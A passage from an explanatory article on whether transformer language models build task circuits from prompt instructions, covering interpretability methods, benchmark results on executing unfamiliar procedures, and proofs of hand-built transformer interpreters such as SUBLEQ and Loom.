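# Do Transformers Build Circuits from Instructions in Their Prompts, and Are the Parts General-Purpose?

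## What it would mean for a prompt to build a circuit

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass every part of the text through a stack of layers. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input, and a user's prompt doesn't change them. Yet a user can describe a task in one sentence, or show a few worked examples, and often get a correct result on a task that may never have appeared in the training data. When the prompt contains examples, researchers call this *in-context learning*.

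A prompt might say "reverse the word, then move each letter one place down the alphabet". For the word "cup", reversing gives "puc", and shifting each letter gives the right answer, "qvd". Training text surely contains reversed words and simple letter-shift ciphers, but it is much harder to know whether it contains the two together in this wording. If a model answers "qvd", something inside it carried out both operations with weights that nobody had adjusted for the purpose. Training may have left behind a complete mechanism for the double operation, which the instruction switches on. The model may instead join a reversing part to a shifting part for this prompt. Or it may have one general mechanism that treats the instruction as a program.

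### From tokens to a prediction

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes before it and two ("R" and "alph") when none does. A short common word like "cup" usually arrives as a single token, so the model has to recover its spelling before it can reverse the letters.

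The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the initial value of the *residual stream* at the token's position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones but does no processing of its own.

A layer contains two types of component. *Attention heads* transform information from some token positions and copy it to others. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time, through many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for every possible next token. One trip from tokens to scores is a *forward pass*. An answer such as "qvd" may take several passes, each adding a token to the input for the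 next.

### How fixed weights give different computations

Leaving aside some rescaling, the output of one attention head at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The matrix W_OV comes from training and is the same for every prompt. It determines what the head copies and in what form. The attention weight aᵢⱼ is the share that position i takes from position j, and the shares for each i add up to one. The head computes these shares afresh each time, by comparing the stream at position i with the stream at every position it can draw on. The matrix used for that comparison is fixed too, but the vectors that go into it depend on the prompt, so the shares do as well.

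Elhage and colleagues separate the two roles with a thought experiment. They imagine running a one-layer model without MLPs, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run the scores are a linear function of the tokens, so any nonlinearity in the first run came from the attention weights.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found attention heads whose W_OV turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", "1" into "2" and "A" into "B". Suppose the user in the running example spells the word out as "c u p", so that each letter has its own position. A head of this kind could attend to p while the model writes the first letter of the answer, then to u, then to c. The attention weights, which the prompt influences, would reverse the order, while the fixed matrix W_OV would turn each letter into the next one in the alphabet. This is only a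 sketch of one possible route, but it shows how a matrix fixed in training could help carry out a new instruction.

MLPs vary with the prompt in a similar way. In the simplest designs, a neuron passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, therefore write the MLP's operation as W₂ D W₁ x, where W₁ and W₂ are fixed matrices and D is a matrix of ones and zeros that depends on the prompt and records which neurons are on. For any single prompt, the whole forward pass then breaks down into a sum of linear paths from input tokens to output, but this breakdown holds only for inputs very close to that prompt.

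*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows algebraically that a forward pass with context is equivalent to one without the context but with a small ("low-rank") update to the MLP weights. This makes the idea of "fixed weights, different computation" exact. It does not distinguish between the three possibilities above, because a prompt that calls up an old skill and a prompt that sets up a new one would both have such an equivalent.

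### Circuits and the experiments that find them

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that causally produces a given behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measurable working definition: a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects two components when one takes in what the other wrote to the residual stream.

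Researchers find circuits by interfering with the model while it runs, mainly through *activation patching*, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures the effect. It takes three passes. In the running example, the clean run might use the original instruction, giving the answer "qvd". The corrupted run would use "up the alphabet" instead of "down", giving "otb". In the third pass, the experimenter repeats one of these runs but overwrites a single component's activation with its value from the other.

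The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting the corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. If the answer moves towards "otb", the component was carrying information about the direction of the shift. Putting the clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to bring "qvd" back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

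*Ablation* removes or neutralises a component's output to see what the model can no longer do. Some experimenters set the output to zero, and others set it to its average over a dataset. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both methods can push the model into states that no real input would produce. Usage varies on whether patching is separate from ablation, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats it as one type of ablation. That paper also lists six choices that define such an experiment, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions.

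These choices can change which circuit an experimenter finds, and so can chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a single copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can also detect real differences. In small transformers that responded to one cue by copying from the prompt and to another by giving a memorised answer, it found circuits that differed in function too. So a different diagram for "reverse, then shift" than for "reverse" alone is by itself poor evidence of a different mechanism.

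A *prompt-built circuit* is the set of components and connections that a prompt makes active for one task while the weights stay fixed. "Runtime circuit" is also a fair description, but it is not an established technical term. The closest term in use is probably "prompt-specific circuit". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt and finds that, even within one task, the circuits cluster by prompt format. *Circuit Tracing* also graphs a model's computation on individual prompts. In both papers, the prompt specifies which run is studied, and the graph does not show whether the arrangement existed before that run.

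Every prompt builds a circuit in a weak sense, because it sets the attention weights and determines which neurons are active. The stronger, disputed claim is that a prompt can make the model form a working circuit that it never used as a whole during training.

### Induction heads

The simplest well-understood case of behaviour set by context is the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as part of a circuit of two heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt contains "cup qvd" and later "cup" again, where each word is one token. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "qvd" also records that "cup" came just before it. When the model reaches the second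 "cup", the induction head matches the current token to this stored information, attends to "qvd" and raises its score as the next token.

This works even on random sequences of tokens, so the heads cannot be relying on a memorised table of which words tend to follow which. Researchers also use random sequences to detect these heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) show a model the same fifty random tokens twice and measure how much attention each head gives, at each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first.

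Training built the matching and copying mechanism, and the prompt supplies everything it copies. If the user now asks for "dog" and the prompt has no earlier "dog", literal copying cannot produce the answer "hpe". Olsson and colleagues proposed that looser versions of the mechanism, which match similar items as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. However, Yin and Steinhardt later found across 12 models that accuracy on tasks taught by examples depended mainly on a different set of heads, whose outputs form *function vectors*, compact representations of the task. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while keeping the leading function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating heads at random.

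### Selection, assembly and interpretation

According to the *selection account*, the prompt selects one of many task circuits already stored in the weights. Olsson and colleagues allude to this view when they distinguish "locating" an ability from learning a new one, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe the internal representation of an instruction as a circuit selector. If this account is right, success in the running example should depend on how familiar the whole task is. A model might manage reversal with a shift of one place but fail with a shift of four, even if it can do a four-place shift alone. Ablating the heads that reverse words in simpler tasks might not harm the double task, because the stored circuit could have its own components for reversing words.

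The *assembly account* holds that the prompt joins existing parts in an arrangement not used as a whole in training. The main argument for it is that, as *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out, the number of possible combinations of skills grows exponentially, so no model can learn each one separately. This suggests that a capable model would need to be able to combine skills, but it doesn't show that models have this ability, and the same paper found that representative open models had only limited ability to combine skills shown in their prompts.

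If a model reverses a word and shifts its letters by combining parts it already has, then ablating the part that shifts letters in plain cipher tasks should also remove the shift from the combined task. Given "cup", the damaged model should answer something like "puc" instead of "qvd". Looking for "puc" inside an undamaged model would be a weaker test, because the model could do the task without ever forming the reversed word. It could shift the letters before reversing them, since the order doesn't change the result, or it could work letter by letter, fetching p and writing q.

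On the *interpreter account*, one general mechanism reads the prompt as a program and executes it. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* explicitly treats prompts as programs and a fixed transformer as their interpreter. If this account is right about trained models, the same components should handle "reverse, then shift" and an unrelated instruction such as "double every vowel, then drop the first letter", with only the contents of the activations differing. Replacing the representation of "one place" with that of "two places" should change the answer to "rwe" without affecting the reversal, while ablating the executor should impair the execution of every sort of written procedure. A procedure's difficulty should depend more on its length than on its rarity.

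Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, show how a stored solution and a general one can compete inside the same small network. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of symbols, each generated by one of K random rules that set the probability of the next symbol. When K was small, the network identified which training rule had produced the sequence and retrieved it from its weights, so it failed on new rules. When K was large, the network used a form of induction head to estimate the rule from the sequence itself, which also worked for new rules. For intermediate values of K, the network first learned the general solution, then replaced it with the stored rules as training continued. A model's mechanism can therefore depend on the variety of its training data and on when training stopped.

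The accounts overlap. An interpreter needs a set of elementary operations, much as a computer's processor has circuits for adding and comparing that its instructions use. A model that follows the instruction step by step, using a stored letter-shifting part, is selecting a part, assembling a procedure and interpreting a text at once. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* makes the same connection, with proofs that prompts for simple subprograms can be combined so that one fixed transformer executes the whole. A model may also write "puc" into its answer before going on to "qvd", so that the text holds the intermediate result and each step is a simpler task.

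Whether a prompt selects a circuit or assembles one depends on the model's training history. An arrangement counts as new only if the model never used it as a whole during training, and an outside experimenter can seldom check that for a large commercial model.

### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

A *general part*, or module, performs the same operation in many different tasks. People who say that a circuit consists of general-purpose parts may mean only that each part serves several tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) study generality in this weaker sense in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They describe a pessimistic alternative in which a model handles every task differently, so that a complete set of circuits is no easier to understand than the model itself. A part can also serve several tasks without performing the same operation in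 each. Gould and colleagues found that the successor head they studied most closely helps to complete acronyms, which looks like a different operation from incrementing letters, days and numbers.

A general part in one model also doesn't imply a counterpart in another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models of similar size on continuing sequences such as days and months. In Pythia 1B, ablating the five heads that best fitted the expected attention pattern cut accuracy by 38 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers cut it by 21 on average. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating the five best-fitting heads cut accuracy by only 2 points.

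Others call parts general-purpose if they can be recombined for new tasks. This requires more than reuse, because each part's output must be in a form that the next part can use. Successor heads illustrate the difficulty. Gould and colleagues split the representation of a token like "February" into its place in a sequence (second) and the sequence it belongs to (months). When they combined the place with a different sequence, they could recover the right token almost every time, but the successor head did not always produce the right successor from the recombined representation. For "reverse, then shift", the reversing part would have to output each letter in a form that the shifting part can increment.

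The remaining meaning comes from Alan Turing's theory of computation, in which a universal machine can carry out any computation given a suitable program. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* shows that a transformer with specially chosen weights can emulate a general-purpose computer, and *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* proves a more limited result for a single fixed attention module and a defined class of algorithms. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show whether training finds them. Universality is a property of a whole system, and it is independent of the other two meanings. A model could contain a letter-shifting part that works in dozens of tasks and combines freely with other parts, and still be unable to run an arbitrary program.

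## How well models carry out unfamiliar procedures

A correct account has to explain which new procedures models carry out correctly, how many steps they manage and what mistakes they make. The results depend heavily on how the experimenter lets the model work. If the model must answer at once, it has only the forward passes that produce the answer. In the running example, it has to find the "q" of "qvd" without writing anything first. If it may reason step by step, it can write "reversed, this is p, u, c" and read that text in later passes. Some companies hide this reasoning from users, but the model still reads it. If it has tools, it can write a few lines of Python that reverse and shift letters, and a computer will run them. Success with tools shows that the model can turn an instruction into a program, but does not show that the network can carry out the steps itself.

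### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

An early way to test for general procedures was to take a task that models did well and change one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. One was two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as base 10. In base 9, for example, 27 + 35 is 63, because the units add up to twelve, which is one nine plus three. Another used ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that list indices start at one instead of zero. In a chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal.

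Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on changed versions of familiar tasks, with and without a request to think step by step. The models mostly did better than chance on the changed tasks but much worse than on the familiar ones, and in some arithmetic tests accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. A model might have ignored the new rule, so they added an easier check for each task, such as asking for the next whole number in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the changed tasks.

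It is hard to change a rule without also changing the difficulty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that addition in base 11 needs an extra digit. But difficulty does not easily explain why all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10, especially since base 16 needs six extra digits. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16. However, GPT-4 tended to do better on the changed version of a problem when it did better on the familiar version, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the models combined some transferable skill with some memorisation.

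Those models are now more than three years old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A later experiment on letter shifting, which is half of the running example, contains a similar change of rule. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked models to replace each letter of a string with the next one, going back to A at the end of the alphabet. Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of the strings entirely right at a length of about 19 with the ordinary 26 letters, but at a length of 12 with an alphabet of only A to D, in which D becomes A. The difference might come from the habit of following D with E, or from the repetition in strings made of only four letters, which makes it harder to keep track of one's place. Counting the wrong answers that contained an E would help to distinguish these explanations.

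### Small errors over many steps

If each step of a procedure succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37. A model that gets 99 steps in a hundred right would therefore fail almost two thirds of 100-step tasks, even if it followed the right procedure every time. The success rate drops to one half at n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. So a failure on a long task need not mean that the model misunderstood the procedure, and a small improvement per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete.

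*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured execution on its own by supplying everything else in the prompt, including a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model then received a list of words, looked up the number for each and kept a running total. This is about the simplest machine a model could be asked to simulate, with one stored number and one kind of instruction.

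When models received one word at a time and had to give each new total directly, almost all of them got the first step right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the words came all at once and the model had to answer directly, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. Models could add far more with step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100 numbers, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% of its totals correct. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per number.

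The next table shows these results alongside Hou and colleagues' letter-shifting results for a 13-letter alphabet. The prompts and reasoning settings differed, so only results in the same column can be safely compared.

| Model | Letters shifted, with half of the strings entirely right | Numbers added, with at least 80% of totals right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | 2,176 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 384 |
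| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 120 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 432 |

All four models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

In practice, errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more wrong totals it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link to in-context learning, since the wrong totals may act as examples of how to answer. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect. Hou and colleagues also found that a constant error rate did not fit any of their 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than pⁿ as the strings got longer.

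Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a reason. At each step the model should attend to a few relevant tokens, but it also gives a little attention to irrelevant ones that look similar. These small errors add up over the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. If there are q directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, and the typical error in each grows in proportion to the length c, the accuracy is

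a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures the noise per token, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2 this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give about 80% at 50 and 40% at 200, a much gentler decline.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which reasoned before answering. The eight tasks included reversing a list, which is the other half of the running example, and a chain of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The formula fitted most of the tasks well. However, a good fit is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because r and q can take different values for each model and task, and Hou and colleagues found that four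 different curves described their own data about equally well. An experiment with a changed prompt gives the proposed cause some further support. When prompted to label each digit in a multiplication with its place, which should make the digits easier to tell apart, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

### Puzzles with the algorithm in the prompt

The best-known test of whether models can follow a supplied procedure uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

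Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and asked for the complete list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With eight or more disks, which take at least 255 moves, almost none of the solutions it tried in its reasoning were correct. They then added a solution algorithm to the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Performance did not improve, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

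If errors on each move were independent, accuracy would have declined more slowly. The Tower of Hanoi takes 31 moves with five disks and 255 with eight, so a model that solved the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time would still solve the eight-disk one about 66% of the time (0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66). Length doesn't explain the differences between puzzles either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves with ten disks, but it failed an 11-move version of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, familiarity mattered more than length, although River Crossing also requires more search.

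*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the experiment did not distinguish between having a solution and writing it out. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were asked to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list has 32,767 moves. So these models could produce the algorithm. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and a model could write the program from memory, so the test doesn't show whether a model can follow an algorithm that it first meets in the prompt. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which also re-examined the puzzles, describes the original failures beyond about eight disks as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences.

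Raju and Netrapalli made memorised move lists useless by numbering ten disks in random order. Their prompt gave a simple rule: write the move number in binary, and the position of the rightmost 1 gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following their curve for accumulated errors. It therefore seems that the models could apply the rule but could not keep applying it without error.

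Later models also failed in some tests that required them to write out every move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on nine puzzles, with models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. Performance on the Tower of Hanoi, it reports, collapsed sharply when the solution became too long for a model to keep track of the position.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, looked at where such errors occur. They gave GPT-5.2, o4-mini and two open models the best strategy for Checkers Jumping and allowed no tools. In one version of the experiment, each move had its own fresh prompt with only the puzzle, the strategy and the current position, so a long text could not be the cause of an error. The model answered each prompt several times, until one answer was three votes ahead. With n pieces on each side the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1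 moves, and GPT-5.2 had these success rates:

| Pieces on each side | Moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% |

The model was almost always right at most positions, but at a few it was wrong more than half the time, and taking more votes only reinforced the error. Different models had trouble with largely different positions. When Pushkin and Abbé let GPT-5.2 work out eight moves ahead before choosing the next one, it solved between 80% and 100% of the puzzles at all five sizes. So with more context, the model could usually apply the strategy even at the difficult positions.

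### Rare programming languages

Programming languages that few people use come closer to a new set of rules. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five languages designed to be strange. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which act on a memory tape. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. The models had probably seen some examples of these languages. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had about 2,000 collections tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, compared with more than 680,000 for Python.

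In *EsoLang-Bench*, five models received the documentation of each language and 80 programming problems. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even when it could see its program's output and correct the program up to five times. Three solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In the workshop abstract, Sharma and Chopra conclude that in-context learning "primarily activates training priors rather than enabling genuine learning". That is close to the selection account, but the results do not prove it, because the rare languages are hard by design.

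The results were very different when models had tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models the same problems in four of the languages, and a workspace where they could edit files and run programs without limit. The table shows the share of problems that GPT-5.4 (at its highest reasoning effort) and Kimi K2.5 solved under each condition.

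| Language | GPT-5.4, documentation only | GPT-5.4, tools | Kimi K2.5, documentation only | Kimi K2.5, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two strongest models in the test, often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, the number of problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. These failures may again have more to do with the length of the programs than with the models' understanding. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. The model then wrote a Python generator, which produced a working program 24,500 bytes long. Writing such a program directly requires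 keeping track of the position on the memory tape throughout.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the strategy on to weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description of the strategy, and 64 when it also received a small library of Python functions for generating Brainfuck. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the library, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10 throughout. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could combine parts that someone else had built, but a description was not enough for them to build the parts themselves. They combined the parts in program files, which does not show that the networks combine their internal parts in the same way.

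### What the mistakes can reveal

A correct answer such as "qvd" is compatible with all three accounts. Written reasoning makes it even harder to tell them apart, because the model can divide a new procedure into familiar steps and needs only a stored circuit for each one. When a model uses tools, the interpreter that executes the program is Python's, which is outside the network.

Mistakes are more informative. In base 9, the sum of 27 and 35 is 63, while 62 is the base-10 answer. Random slips should produce 64 about as often as 62, so a large excess of 62s would suggest that the model had used base-10 addition. Models seem to have made a similar mistake in Whitespace, where their programs often contained visible characters, as programs in nearly every other language do.

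Mistakes of this kind favour the selection account, but a general-purpose part can also be biased towards familiar operations. Suppose a model is told to reverse a word and shift its letters by four places, but often shifts them by one. The experimenter should test the four-place shift alone. If the same mistake is just as common there, the shifting part may be at fault, and any circuit that used it would make the same mistake. If the mistake appears only in the combined task, the model is more likely to have selected a stored circuit for a more familiar combination.

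Errors that grow only with length instead favour the interpreter account. Raju and Netrapalli's Tower of Hanoi results are consistent with that account, but a model that repeats a stored procedure many times would also accumulate errors. A better test is to compare accuracy on a common procedure and an invented one, with equally difficult steps, at several lengths. If accuracy is the same on both at every length, familiarity with the whole procedure makes no difference. The interpreter account predicts this result, and so does the assembly account if the model knows the individual parts of both procedures equally well. Lower accuracy on the invented procedure even in the shortest tasks would suggest that the model had trouble setting it up.

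GPT-5.2 consistently failed at particular positions in Checkers Jumping, even though the prompt included the strategy and each move was a separate task. These results fit neither pattern. An interpreter that applied the rule the same way everywhere would not fail this way, but one that relied on imperfect parts might.

Errors can also show that a model has changed its method. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition varied so erratically with the length of the numbers that Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely. They suspected that the model was using different algorithms for different lengths. When they gave it a prompt that made it split the numbers into digits and follow one fixed algorithm, and that didn't include the word "addition", its accuracy followed the expected curve. If they are right, the model had several ways of adding numbers, and the prompt's wording helped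 determine which one it used.

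## Proofs that a fixed transformer can run a program written in its prompt

The interpreter account requires a network whose weights stay the same while the prompt determines what it computes. Several groups have proved that such networks exist, mostly by choosing the weights directly instead of training them. Their designs show which parts an interpreter needs and how accurate those parts must be. Only a few experiments have tested whether training produces anything similar.

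### A lookup table

The smallest interpreter is a single attention head that reads a table. Suppose the prompt pairs each letter with a replacement: a with e, b with f, and so on, for a shift of four places. Each entry has a key, which represents the letter to look up, and a value, which represents its replacement. Given the letter c, the head compares it with every key and obtains a score sⱼ for each of the n entries. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

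aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by aⱼ. The right entry never gets all the weight, because every term in the sum is positive. But suppose its key scores higher than every other key by at least D. Each wrong entry then gets at most e^(−D) times the weight of the right entry, which is itself less than one. So the wrong entries together get at most

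(n − 1)e^(−D)

For ten entries and a gap of 10, this is about 0.0004. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove the same bound in *Theoretical Foundations of Prompt Engineering*, and also prove that the output error is at most this weight times the largest distance between the right value and a wrong one. The gap D needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries n, so a gap of about 22 is enough to keep the same accuracy with a million entries.

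Changing the table changes the function without changing the weights. There are 26²⁶ (about 6 × 10³⁶) ways to assign a letter to each letter of the alphabet, and this one head can carry out any of them. No network could store so many functions separately. But the head can only look things up. It cannot reverse a word, and if a letter has no entry in the table, it returns a blend of the entries that match best. To run a program, a network also has to store intermediate results and decide which step comes next.

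### A computer with one instruction

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou and colleagues (2023) added these abilities. They chose a transformer's weights so that it works as a computer when its output is fed back in as its next input. Papailiopoulos, one of the designers, explains in the essay *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026) that they wanted the simplest possible instruction set and found one with a single instruction, SUBLEQ ("subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero").

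A SUBLEQ instruction has three numbers, a, b and c. The computer subtracts the number in memory cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. With enough memory, this one kind of instruction is enough to write any program, although even simple operations take several instructions. To add cell X to cell Y, for example, a program can use a spare cell Z that contains zero. It subtracts X from Z, then Z from Y, then Z from itself. If X is 3 and Y is 4, Z becomes −3, Y becomes 7 and Z returns to zero.

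The transformer's input contains the program, the memory and a program counter, which records the number of the current instruction. Each forward pass executes one instruction in five stages:

1. An attention head compares the program counter with the address of each instruction and copies a, b and c from the one that matches.
2. Other heads use a and b as addresses and copy the contents of those two cells.
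3. MLPs subtract one number from the other.
4. Attention writes the result to cell b.
5. MLPs check whether the result is zero or less and set the program counter to c or to the next instruction.

The first two stages are table lookups keyed by address. Papailiopoulos counts nine layers in the design, and Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, counts ten. Either count limits only what one pass can do, and the loop can run for as many passes as the program needs. Papailiopoulos describes the design as an early proof that a fixed-size model can carry out arbitrarily long computations if it produces enough output.

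### Twenty-two operations and one subtraction

Loom, which Turkcan designed and published in April 2026, executes 22 operations with eight layers, only one of which does the main arithmetic. The second layer identifies the operation in each instruction and prepares two numbers whose difference is the desired result. The fourth layer then subtracts one from the other, whatever the operation is. To copy a number, for instance, the layer subtracts zero from it. Turkcan proved that this layer gives the right answer for all inputs and also checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

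Loom represents each binary digit as +1 or −1, and in the standard version an address has ten digits. A perfect match scores 10, and an address that differs in one digit scores 8. The head multiplies all scores by 10 before applying the softmax, so the gap D is 20, and the wrong entries among 1,024 positions together get no more than about two millionths of the weight. (The head's own position ties with the right entry, and the MLP corrects for that.) If a stored digit has drifted by up to 0.1, the last layer resets it to exactly +1 or −1, so small errors do not build up from one instruction to the next.

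A compiler translates programs from a subset of C. The standard version of the transformer has 4.7 million parameters and room for 928 instructions, enough for a playable game of Snake, which takes 210. A smaller version can run a Sudoku solver of 284 instructions. Each version uses the same weights for every program it runs.

The subtraction layer is a general part, since later layers can use its output in any program. Ablating it would break both Snake and the Sudoku solver, whereas ablating the neurons that recognise one operation would break only the programs that use that operation. Circuit diagrams for Snake and the Sudoku solver would look nearly the same, because much the same components run both. An experimenter would have to read the program from the activations to tell them apart. Hand-built models like this can also be used to test methods for finding circuits, because their circuits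 are known in advance.

Unlike a language model, Loom lets every position read every other, including later ones, and overwrites its memory on each pass. A design that the company Percepta presented in March 2026 is closer to ordinary text generation. According to Turkcan, who credits the design to Tzamos, it runs WebAssembly, a low-level code that web browsers can execute, inside a seven-layer transformer. The model has only 36 numbers per token in its residual stream, and its 18 attention heads have two dimensions each. It receives the program as tokens and writes a record of the execution one token at a time. The record keeps growing, but a special storage method keeps the computation for step t roughly proportional to the logarithm of t.

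### Putting one network's weights into another's prompt

A prompt can also contain the numbers that define another network. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (ICLR 2026) proves such results for attention layers without MLPs. Its theorems cover two modes that differ in how much the prompt controls.

In the *task-specific mode*, the designer builds an attention head for one algorithm. For any continuously differentiable function f, there is a single head that approximates f(wᵀx − y) to any desired accuracy. Here x is an input, y is its correct output, and w is a list of coefficients, so wᵀx − y is the error of a linear prediction. The prompt supplies x, y and w, but the head's weights depend on f.

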